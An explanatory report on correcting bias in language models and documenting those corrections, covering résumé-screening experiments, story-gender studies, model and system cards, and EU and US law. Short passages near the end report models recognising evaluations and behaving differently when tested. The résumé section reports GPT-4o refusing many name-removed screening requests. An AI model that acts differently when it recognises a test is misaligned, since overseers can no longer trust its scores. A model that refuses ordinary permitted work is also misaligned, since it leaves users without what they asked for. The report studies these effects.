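*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) is the classic warning about superficial corrections. It examined two well-known methods for removing gender from word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems used to represent words. One method subtracts the gender direction from the vector of every neutral word after training. The other trains the vectors so that most of the gender information ends up in a single number, which the developer then discards. Both methods did well on the measure their inventors had chosen, which was how much closer a word is to "he" than to "she".

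But the neutral words had hardly moved relative to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, yet it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias, half leaning male and half female, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier predicted the original leaning of the other 4,000 with 89% accuracy for the first method and 97% for the second, compared with more than 98% before correction. Random guessing would score 50%. A system that sorts résumés could pick up the same cues.

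Information that a classifier can recover from a model doesn't always affect the model's decisions. Görge and colleagues cite research in which removing bias from word vectors had no effect, or a harmful one, on the applications that used them. A developer should therefore check both what information the model still contains and how it behaves.

Taking names off résumés can also leave clues to an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some models then favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. College names can signal things other than race, but editing the models to suppress their internal signals for race and gender also reduced this preference.

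A correction can also damage the rest of the model. Karvonen and Marks first tried deleting the race and gender directions outright, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They then moved every input to the midpoint between the groups instead. With *h* for the activations and *v* for the direction, as before, and *b* for the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it, the new activations are

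*h* − (*h* · *v* − *b*)*v*.

The correction kept the gap in interview rates below 2.5 points in every test. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, two models lost less than half a point, but Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points and the smaller Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. A developer who measures only bias would miss these losses, and whether a 3.7-point loss is acceptable depends on the product.

Sometimes a correction removes a useful function. After Google Photos labelled Black users as apes, Google eventually stopped the product from recognising primates at all. Biderman and colleagues report that Google Photos still cannot recognise gorillas more than a decade later.

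A gap between groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse, as with the cases of disease that models missed after reweighing. Reporting each group's rate before and after the correction, along with the gap, shows which happened.

Overcorrection is easy to miss when a score measures only the distance from balance. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model that Görge and colleagues tested used male words in 71% of its sentences about stereotypically male jobs. With plain word swapping, it used female words in 85% of them, which is further from balance. Word swapping also overshot in their largest model.

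### When the right answer differs between groups

Most bias tests score a model higher for treating groups identically, which is sometimes the wrong goal. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a model corrected to describe the same risk to both would pass a test of equal treatment but give bad medical advice. Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers came from a related failure to account for cases where a group's identity is a matter of fact.

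In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a test of 16,000 questions in eight sets. They scored whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should separately from whether it refrains when it should not, so a model that always treats groups alike or always separates them fails one of the two measures. Across ten models, they found that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire by suppressing distinctions that the answer requires.

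Good tests also separate questions of fact from questions of value. A developer can check an answer about disease rates against medical statistics. Statistics can't settle whether a scholarship should favour a group that universities once excluded, so to test answers to that question, developers need to state a target, as they do for any other correction. They can put both kinds of question in the same test set, provided they don't average the results into one fairness score.

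### What the résumé experiments found

Early tests of language models in hiring used short, simple prompts, and a sentence telling the model to ignore race and sex removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks repeated such tests, then made them more realistic. They changed the names on real information technology résumés and added a company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The prompts still warned against discrimination.

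The gaps came back when the researchers added details from Meta's careers page. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Across all the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

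Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex. Reading a model's stated reasons therefore can't replace comparing its decisions when a candidate's apparent race or sex is changed.

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models on entry-level job adverts from the United States, asking each for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no reliable preference by race or gender.

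Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether the preference for women was limited to English. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format, attached twelve male and twelve female first names with the same surname, and asked five models for scores out of ten. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the difference was significant for four of the models.

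They then tested two corrections. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender made little difference overall, and Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that had shown no significant preference, developed one. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o refused 42% of those requests because the text that replaced the names conflicted with the model's own safety filter. An employer who checked only the returned scores would have missed the refusals and concluded that removing names had worked completely.

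In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a preference in the other direction. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

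The male and female versions also differed in wording. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", because the researchers wanted to reproduce how people often describe candidates. So they took 300 résumés and paired some male names with the female wording and some female names with the male wording. They tested four models in two roles, and male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they explained between about a third and three-fifths of the gap. Without this experiment, a reader could easily have attributed the whole gap to the candidate's sex.

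Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of the 36 differences between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Black names got slightly higher ratings, by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the result is compatible with a small preference. For rankings in lending and emergency care, the test was too weak to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier work.

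### Why the results disagree

| | Question put to the model | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview, with company details | Black candidates and women |
| Gao and colleagues | Call back, yes or no | White candidates and men in the 2023 model; mostly Black candidates and women since |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score out of ten, in Japanese | Women in four of five models |
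| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men in all five models; race varied |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, decision or ranking | No reliable difference |

Differences between the models tested explain only part of the disagreement between the studies, because two models appear in both the American call-back study and the Japanese scoring study, and each gave different results in the two. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender preference on call-backs but clearly favoured women in the Japanese scores. Llama 3.3 70B favoured women on call-backs but not significantly in the Japanese scores. Finding no significant preference in one test was therefore not enough to show that either model was fair.

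Results for the oldest model, GPT-3.5, are even less consistent. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, and they relied on that one model to argue that the bias had reversed between generations. But Hoffstedde and colleagues cite JobFair, an earlier benchmark, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested. The two studies may have used different versions of the model. Even so, the evidence for a switch from favouring men to favouring women is weak. The finding that thirteen later models showed no significant preference for white names is better supported.

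What the model is asked to produce also matters. When asked to estimate a salary, it may predict what the market pays, which is often less for women, whereas when asked whether to interview someone, it may judge what an employer should do. A model could have learned to answer these questions in opposite ways, though none of the experiments tests this explanation directly.

The form of the test also affects what it can show. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates who were identical except for their names, the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did so only 2% of the time when the researchers disguised the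 comparison by varying the candidates' qualifications. Since the undisguised version always produced ties, only the disguised one could reveal anything about how the models rank people.

In those disguised rankings, being listed first was worth 0.11 places, at least about as much as any effect of race. A test that always lists one group first will find a bias that has nothing to do with the group. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. Rewording the instructions seemed to turn the advantage of Black names into a penalty, until they noticed that the Black and white names had come with different applications. When the applications matched, the wording had almost no effect.

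A preference for women or Black candidates could have causes other than developers overdoing a correction. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training caused the shift, and Hoffstedde and colleagues mention the same possibility, but neither study tests it. Human raters could have rewarded such answers without being asked to, or the preference could come from the text the models were trained on. Karvonen and Marks tested one explanation by deleting phrases such as "people from all backgrounds" from Meta's company description in the prompt. The preference stayed about the same size, so the company's language about diversity was probably not the cause. The prompt still included instructions against discrimination, which may have contributed.

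Showing that a deliberate correction reversed a model's preference requires comparing the same model before and after the correction, on the same résumés. Usually only the developer can do that. Until a developer publishes such a comparison, anyone who finds that a model favours women in a test can only guess that the developer overcorrected.

### Missing female characters in children's stories

A study of talking animals raises the same problem of identifying the cause. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) presented the results of *Neutrality Bites* in June, and the news covered them in August. They asked six models to continue a sentence in which an animal, whose sex is not given, says it must go somewhere. They used seven animals and four destinations (a farm, a kitchen, a river and a shop) and collected 23,800 very short stories. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and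 its results closely matched the researchers' own labels on a sample of 200.

The comparison used 1,327 people's answers to an almost identical prompt, which had only the river as a destination. The last column below shows the female share of characters whose sex the writer specified.

| | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
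| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Across all the stories, 2.2% had a female animal and 40.6% had a male one. More than half of the female characters were cats, and only 8 of 3,400 bears were female. The river stories allow the fairest comparison with people. In those, the models wrote somewhat fewer male characters than people did, but only about a fifth as many female ones. The people were readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, and may not be typical, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

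Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality can erase women. Calling a character "the bear" or "it" succeeds if a developer wants to avoid assigning a sex without reason, but fails badly if the developer wants girls to find characters like themselves in stories. A test that recorded only how often a model avoids gender would rank OLMo 3 highest and would not detect the missing female characters. Finkley and colleagues therefore want tests to count neutral characters without treating neutrality as the ideal, and want developers to aim for a more equal spread of identities.

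The study is much weaker on why the models behave this way. Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use neutrality as a safeguard against gender bias. In *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis and notes that outsiders can "only poke at" mostly proprietary models. The table gives it little support. If neutral wording were reducing the number of female characters, the most neutral models should have the fewest, but OLMo 3 is the most neutral and has the second-highest share of female characters, while GPT-5.1 is the least neutral and has hardly any. Developers may also never have considered animals, and Finkley and colleagues chose to study animals partly because they expected this. OLMo 3 is open source, so a good first test would be to run the same prompt on its versions from before and after later training.

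### Why every correction needs its own test

A developer could calculate the effect of a correction in advance if there were a theory connecting data to behaviour. Such a theory exists for one property of language models, how well they predict text. Scaling laws are formulas that relate this property to a model's size and the computing power used to train it, and companies use them to plan training and to notice when it is going wrong. Biderman and colleagues point out that nobody has an equivalent for bias. Researchers can measure the bias of a finished model, but they cannot work out in advance which changes to the data would produce the balance they want.

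Testing a correction is difficult partly because a language model goes through several stages of training, and each may amplify, preserve or weaken a bias. Biderman and colleagues cite a partial explanation from work on image classifiers and similar systems, which found that models exaggerate a bias mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the thing the model is supposed to identify. The exaggeration also varied with the model's capacity and overconfidence. But those were controlled experiments on models that sort examples into categories, and nobody has traced the same process through the full training of a language model.

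Biderman and colleagues describe three abilities that would mark progress: predicting a model's bias before training ends, changing course during training, and finally designing the training to produce a chosen result. They argue that a fix found by trial and error, even one that works well, offers little guidance about the next model, which may be larger or have different data. The résumé experiments support this, since changing the prompt alone brought a bias back. A developer who reuses a correction on a new model therefore has to test it again.

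## What a record of a correction should contain

Developers have to retest a correction on each new model, perhaps years later, and whoever does so needs to know what the first team changed and what it wanted to achieve. The several standard forms for describing datasets, models and finished products have broader purposes, so each has room for part of this information, but none has a dedicated entry for what a particular correction was meant to achieve.

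### Forms that describe data

A datasheet is a set of written answers to questions about one dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their questions range from why the creators made the dataset to who maintains it, and creators can record corrections in their answers to several of them. If the dataset isn't representative of the larger collection it came from, the creators explain why, for example because they wanted to cover a more diverse range of cases. They would record targeted collection there. They record filtering and relabelling under preprocessing, and note whether they kept the raw data.

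The preprocessing questions cover what the creators did, but not what they wanted the data to look like afterwards. No question requires figures from before and after a correction. A developer who relabelled the invented hiring record could truthfully report changing twelve labels and keeping the originals without mentioning that the aim was equal hiring rates.

Weights are even easier to leave out of the record. They change how much each example counts in training without changing the examples, so the team that prepares the dataset and the team that trains the model may each regard them as part of the other's work.

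Bender and Friedman proposed a similar form for language datasets in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). The current version, from McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), splits a filter between two entries, with the search terms and technical steps under preprocessing and the reasons under "curation rationale". Including the reasons comes closer to recording a target, because people who explain why they removed certain sentences will usually describe what they wanted to keep. The form handles relabelling less well. Its preprocessing entry excludes annotations, the labels that people or programs attach to the data, and the statement only links to separate documents about how those were made, so a reader would have to follow the link to discover that someone had changed the labels.

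Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops shared practices for the AI industry, combined questions from several earlier forms in its *ABOUT ML Reference Document*. The document goes further than those forms on data. It suggests that developers record how they corrected for sampling error and checked that the correction worked, which examples they filtered out and why, and what proportion of the total these made up. It also suggests recording major judgement calls, including those made in correcting, removing or weighing data.

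That would cover DALL·E 2's weights. However, the Partnership lets each team decide which judgement calls are major by comparing them with the norms of its field. A team in a field where equal selection rates are the default might not consider choosing them a judgement call.

### Forms that describe models and methods

A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues designed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), mainly to show how well a model works for different groups and combinations of groups, with margins of error where possible. A correction could go under the basic details, which include "fairness constraints or other applied approaches", or under the ethical considerations, which include the steps developers took to reduce risks.

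"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a model from Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Version 1 of the model did badly on comments containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", and version 5 treated the different groups much more equally. The card reports results for both versions but doesn't explain what the developers changed between them, which they described in a separate post. Someone with only the card would know that a correction had worked but could not repeat it.

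*BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a form for the methods themselves. Its six sections cover:

- the method's name, version and licence
- how it works and what kinds of task and data it suits
- where in the making of a model it acts, and with which models
- what definition of fairness it uses, and whether it guarantees that result
- what software it needs
- which datasets people have tested it on

The paper also checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five software toolkits. For 13 of them, the documentation did not make clear whether the method could handle more than a single two-way split, such as men and women. A developer would then be unsure whether the method could help with errors concentrated on darker-skinned women. The paper marks even the definition of fairness as unclear for the version of reweighing in IBM's AIF360, although the method's formula builds in equal selection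 rates.

A BiMi Sheet describes a method in general and doesn't record who used it, on which model, or with what results. A complete account of one correction might therefore need a datasheet for the data, a BiMi Sheet for the method and a model card for the results, plus a statement of the target, which none of the three requires.

### A minimum record

A short record for each correction would be easier to write and to find. It should begin with the bias the developer found and the measure it used, because selection rates and error rates can give conflicting results. It should then give the suspected cause and the evidence for it, because a later team will look for more patients if the listed cause is "too few Black patients" but will change the label if the cause is "the label is cost, not illness."

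The record should then state the target, who chose it, and why. Engineers can often work out a formula from old code, but they can't learn from the code whether anybody considered a different target or who had the authority to decide.

The record should describe the change in enough detail for another engineer to both repeat and undo it. Depending on the correction, this includes the weights, the list of swapped words or the full text of an instruction, along with the location of the uncorrected data or model. The record should also specify where the correction applies, since changing one product's instructions does not affect other products that use the same model.

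Developers should report results for each group before and after the correction. Reporting only the gap between groups would hide the harm that reweighing did to qualified men in the invented hiring record. If the correction involved further training, developers should also report results for the comparison model trained on ordinary data.

The record should have an entry for side effects, such as the refusals and lower exam scores in the résumé experiments, which a bias measure alone would have missed. It should have another for uses in which nobody tested the correction, since adding a real company's description to a prompt was enough to bring a bias back. The last entry should give the date and the exact version of the data, the model and any standing instructions.

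Some entries will be unknown. McMillan-Major and Bender advise creators to state when they don't have a piece of information. That is especially useful here because if the space for side effects is blank, a reader can't tell whether the developer looked and found none or never looked.

### The record for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's 2022 post on the training data for DALL·E 2 is unusually detailed for a company's account of a correction. The company weighted the images to undo an imbalance that its safety filters had caused. The table sorts the post's contents into the entries of the minimum record.

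| Entry | Supplied | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bias found and how measured | Filters cut "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%; the prompt "a ceo" gave almost only men | The full list of words; counts of men and women in the generated images |
| Suspected cause | Sexualised pictures of women in the original data; possibly biased filters | A test that separates the two |
| Target | The balance of the unfiltered data | Who chose it |
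| Exact change | The formula, the type of classifier behind it and a worked example | The code and the filters' thresholds |
| Group results before and after | Changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% | Results by race; figures for DALL·E 2's own images |
| Side effects | Nothing | Effects on image quality and explicit content |
| Uses not tested | A warning that word counts are only a proxy | Any list of such uses |
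| Version and date | The product's name | The versions of the data and model; the date of the change |

The post is strongest on method, and a competent engineer could build a similar system from it.

The evidence that the correction worked is weaker. OpenAI's comparison of pictures used an earlier model and prompts that had already revealed the problem, so it can't show whether the correction worked for other prompts. OpenAI promises further evaluation of DALL·E 2 itself, but its post gives no results by group for that model.

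The missing side effects matter because the weights favor images that resemble those the filters removed, many of which were sexual. A reader would want to know whether the corrected model produced more explicit pictures. The same post describes a comparison of this sort for a different change, the removal of near-duplicate images. OpenAI trained one model with the duplicates and one without, and people who compared the results slightly preferred the model trained without them. The post describes no equivalent check for the weights.

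The post also gives conflicting figures, which leave it unclear whether the correction went slightly too far or not quite far enough. One passage gives the original reductions as 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man". A later passage swaps these figures, then lists the reductions after weighting in the same order, as 1% for "man" and −1% (an increase) for "woman". If the later order is right, the ratio of "woman" to "man" ended about 2% above its level in the unfiltered data. If the order is wrong, the ratio ended about 2% below that level. Either result is much better than the roughly 9% shortfall that the first passage implies before the correction.

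### What recent system cards disclose

A system card describes a product or model as its developer releases it, including the results of safety tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one with each major release. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, groups tests on bias with tests on usage rules and users' wellbeing. It describes performance on all of them as "broadly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 5, and adds that the new model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts.

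These are test results, and the summary doesn't connect them to any correction. Someone who reads only the summary learns that little changed, but not how biased either model was, against whom, or what Anthropic had done about it. Comparisons with the previous model can also hide a slow decline. Suppose that each of five successive models is one percentage point worse than the last on some measure of bias, and that every summary accurately calls the difference small. The fifth model is then five points worse than the model before the first.

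Outside reviewers may not catch this either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) says that after reading many such cards he concentrates on what is new. That is a sensible way to read a long document, but a bias that stays the same from one model to the next will get little attention.

Anthropic's June summary for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more informative, but about a different problem. The models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and there was room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) on its website, claude.ai, and that it was working on a fix in training for later models. In two sentences, the summary gives the problem, the correction, where it applies and what remains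 to be done. The same paragraph reports only that the models performed much like earlier ones on bias. Anthropic could have described a bias correction just as briefly if it had made one.

A record should also specify where a correction applies, because instructions on claude.ai don't apply when another company uses the model in its own product. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test there can give a better result than a test of the model alone. An employer who builds a résumé-screening tool on such a model needs bias results for the model without those instructions, and preferably for the finished tool.

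OpenAI's newer cards for its image generators can be less detailed than older ones. The 2023 card for DALL·E 3 compared several versions of a correction, but the 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't include a target or any figures on bias.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that links each reported result to information about the test and to a log of the run, which would contain the prompts, the model's answers, the scores and the settings. The paper finds no earlier format that links all of these. An outsider could use the log to check whether a developer used the same prompts and settings before and after a correction, but would still need a separate record of the correction, because the format documents tests and not changes to the model.

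### Vague entries

Some accounts of corrections are too vague to show what kind of correction was made. For example, Google said it had "tuned" Gemini's image feature, but an engineer repairing a similar fault would need to know which kind of correction Google had used.

The wording of a form can encourage vague answers. One of Partnership on AI's sample questions, borrowed from an earlier form, is whether a service performs "any bias detection and remediation". A company could answer "yes" whether it had balanced its entire training set or only added one sentence to a prompt. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

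Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues moved each question to the stage of work it applied to. For the same reason, a question about the correction target probably belongs beside the questions about filtering and labelling. In a model card, however, the prompt about steps taken to reduce risks is under ethical considerations, near the end.

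Reports of results can be vague too. In its post, OpenAI reports that weighting helped with "most of the keywords" it checked, and elsewhere describes counting a handful. If there were six, "most" could mean four, with the other two unchanged or worse. OpenAI could have listed all the words and their frequencies in a few lines.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's November card. The post examines how often Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to recognise a test and let that affect a choice, reported as 43% of test conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It argues that confusing wording and missing results leave the true frequency unclear, and that the card gives little indication of how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

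The complaint concerns tests of a model's general conduct, but it also applies to bias tests. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking experiment, models usually recognised undisguised fairness tests. Developers should therefore include the test prompts in the record of a correction, or at least state whether they disguised the prompts' purpose. Otherwise, a low bias score could mean only that the model behaves well when it recognises a test.

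### Records that fall out of date

An accurate record can become misleading within a few months. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues recommend updating a model card with every release. In their toxicity example, the results for version 1 would have given a badly wrong idea of version 5. McMillan-Major and Bender want each version of a dataset to have its own version of the data statement. They recommend drafting the statement before collection begins, because people forget the reasons for their decisions. They also recommend having someone from outside the project interview the team to find gaps.

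Commercial models change quickly, which makes corrections demanding to document. A bias result for "Claude" with no version number would soon be almost useless, because Anthropic published system cards for at least four releases between 9 June and 9 November 2026, the last for the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A dated list of changes helps with mistakes in the document itself. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with one. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected several figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable", and changed the setting it reported as Fable 5's best on one test. The two names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a wrong label could lead readers to link a result to the wrong safeguards. Anyone who had saved the first version could use the list to see which statements no longer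 held.

When a product changes, its developer needs to do more than edit the document. Once a developer rewrites a system prompt, the published results describe a system that people no longer use. Partnership on AI recommends recording when and why a developer updated a model, and keeping the old version. Keeping the old version is particularly important for corrections, because without it nobody can repeat a before-and-after comparison.

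Different teams can also write records that are each correct but misleading when read alone. Partnership on AI gives the example of one team writing that a system keeps no logs of its use, while another team working on an earlier part of the same system does keep them. DALL·E 2 had a similar division in 2022, when its training weights and the words added to users' prompts had different targets. Someone who read only about the weights would have expected its images of chief executives to show mostly men. A company can prevent this by keeping one list of every correction active in a product, with the target of each.

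A detailed record of a correction is easier to check than a vague one. An auditor who has the uncorrected model, the exact change and the original test can repeat the correction and see whether it produces the reported results. Checking matters because a developer can fill in any form dishonestly. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and suggest using it alongside outside audits. Gebru and colleagues likewise do not offer datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains.

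## What the law requires developers to record

Datasheets, model cards and system cards are mostly voluntary, and many developers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in which only 44.2% of the models had a model card. Some records are now compulsory under the European Union's AI Act, a United States federal memorandum (M-26-04), and state laws in Colorado (SB 26-189) and California (AB 2013). The table shows how these rules stood in early December 2026.

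| Rule | Who must record | Who may see it | Start | Does it cover corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers | Regulators and certifying bodies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, but no entry for the target |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Anyone who uses data on race or health to find or correct bias | Data protection authorities | In force since 27 July 2026 | Only why they needed the data |
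| AI Act, training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | The public | 2 August 2025, enforced a year later | No, only the data |
| M-26-04 | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | The agency that is buying | 11 December 2025 | Partly, if the agency requests more than the minimum |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers of tools used in major decisions about people | Businesses that use the tools | 1 January 2027 | Only through notices of important changes |
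| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | The public | 1 January 2026 | Whether and why they processed the data |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act's most detailed documentation duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and an organisation that uses it a "deployer".

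The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used.

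Article 10 covers most of the causes of bias. Developers must consider their assumptions about what the data measure. This requirement would have drawn attention to the hospital program's use of cost as a proxy for illness. Developers must also look especially hard for bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when models learn from text and pictures made by other models.

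But Article 10 doesn't specify what a correction should achieve. A firm with the invented hiring record could equalise either selection rates or error rates and argue that its choice was an appropriate measure. The article also covers only the data used for training and testing, so it doesn't apply to a correction made by steering the model or adding an instruction to its prompt.

Article 11 goes further by requiring technical documentation of the whole system. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 10, so a developer that reduced a bias to comply has to explain how. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which the table compares with the minimum record of a correction.

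| Entry in the minimum record | Closest requirement in Annex IV | What a developer could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Bias found and how measured | Metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, and why the performance metrics are suitable | Biases it found and removed before the final tests |
| Suspected cause | Where the data came from and how it was selected and labelled | The diagnosis |
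| Target | Key design choices with their rationale, what the system optimises for, and decisions about trade-offs | A stated target, and who chose it |
| Exact change | Development steps, data cleaning, and relevant changes over the system's life | Enough detail to undo the change |
| Group results before and after | Accuracy for specific groups | Results without the correction |
| Side effects | Foreseeable unintended outcomes | A comparison with the uncorrected model |
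| Uses not tested | Intended purpose and limits on performance | A list of such uses |
| Version and date | Version number, and dated and signed test reports | Little |

The whole minimum record could fit under these headings, but a less conscientious developer could describe reweighing as routine data preparation and leave out its target. A regulator could object that the rationale for a key design choice was missing, but would first have to recognise that the developer had made one.

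Annex IV also covers some corrections that Article 10 does not. Developers must describe how they used or modified systems that other companies had already trained, so they must document fine-tuning a purchased model to reduce bias. Small and medium-sized companies may give the same information on a simplified form that the Commission must create.

National authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some products before sale, can read this documentation, but job applicants can't. Equality bodies, the public agencies that deal with discrimination, can seek access through the national authority that supervises the system. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the European network of these bodies, has sections on looking for bias in a system's performance measures and data requirements.

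Many hiring tools run on another company's model, and the tool's developer may not know what corrections that company made. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the original developer of a system to share information with any firm that turns it into a high-risk one. The original developer must give the firm enough documentation to assess compliance and tell it about known limitations and failures. These would seem to include a known tendency to favour women's résumés. The original developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

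None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Those for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. It set a start date of 2 August 2028 for the duties on regulated products. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the dates changed because of delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

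A developer that put at least one unit of a system on the market before those dates can keep selling the same type and model afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The recital on this point doesn't specify whether a bias correction counts as a significant change. If it does, correcting an old hiring tool would make the full set of duties apply, which gives the developer a reason not to correct it. Discrimination law would apply to the tool's decisions either way.

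### Measuring racial bias without data on race

To compare error rates between racial groups, a developer has to know each person's race. Many European companies don't hold this information, because racial or ethnic origin is special category data, the personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Sex is not in this category, so a developer can usually compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs a special legal ground to find out whether the errors are concentrated among Black women.

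One workaround is to guess people's race from their names or addresses, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a firm selects 40% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size, and the developer guesses the wrong group for a fifth of the people in each. A fifth of the people it assigns to the first group then belong to the second, so the first group's measured selection rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%, or 36%. The second group's measured rate is 24%. The developer therefore measures a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20.

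Invented data avoid the problem for some tests. The résumé experiments needed no information about any real person's race, because the researchers chose the names themselves. That method shows how a name affects a model's output, but not whether its training records were fair. Obermeyer and colleagues needed real patients' records to find the fault in the hospital program. Developers can also ask people for explicit consent to use such data, but job applicants may feel unable to refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

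The AI Act's answer is Article 4a, which the amending regulation introduced in place of a narrower rule in Article 10. It permits developers to use special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions, in addition to the usual data protection rules:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
- the developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes
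- only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access
- no other party receives the data or has access to it
- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
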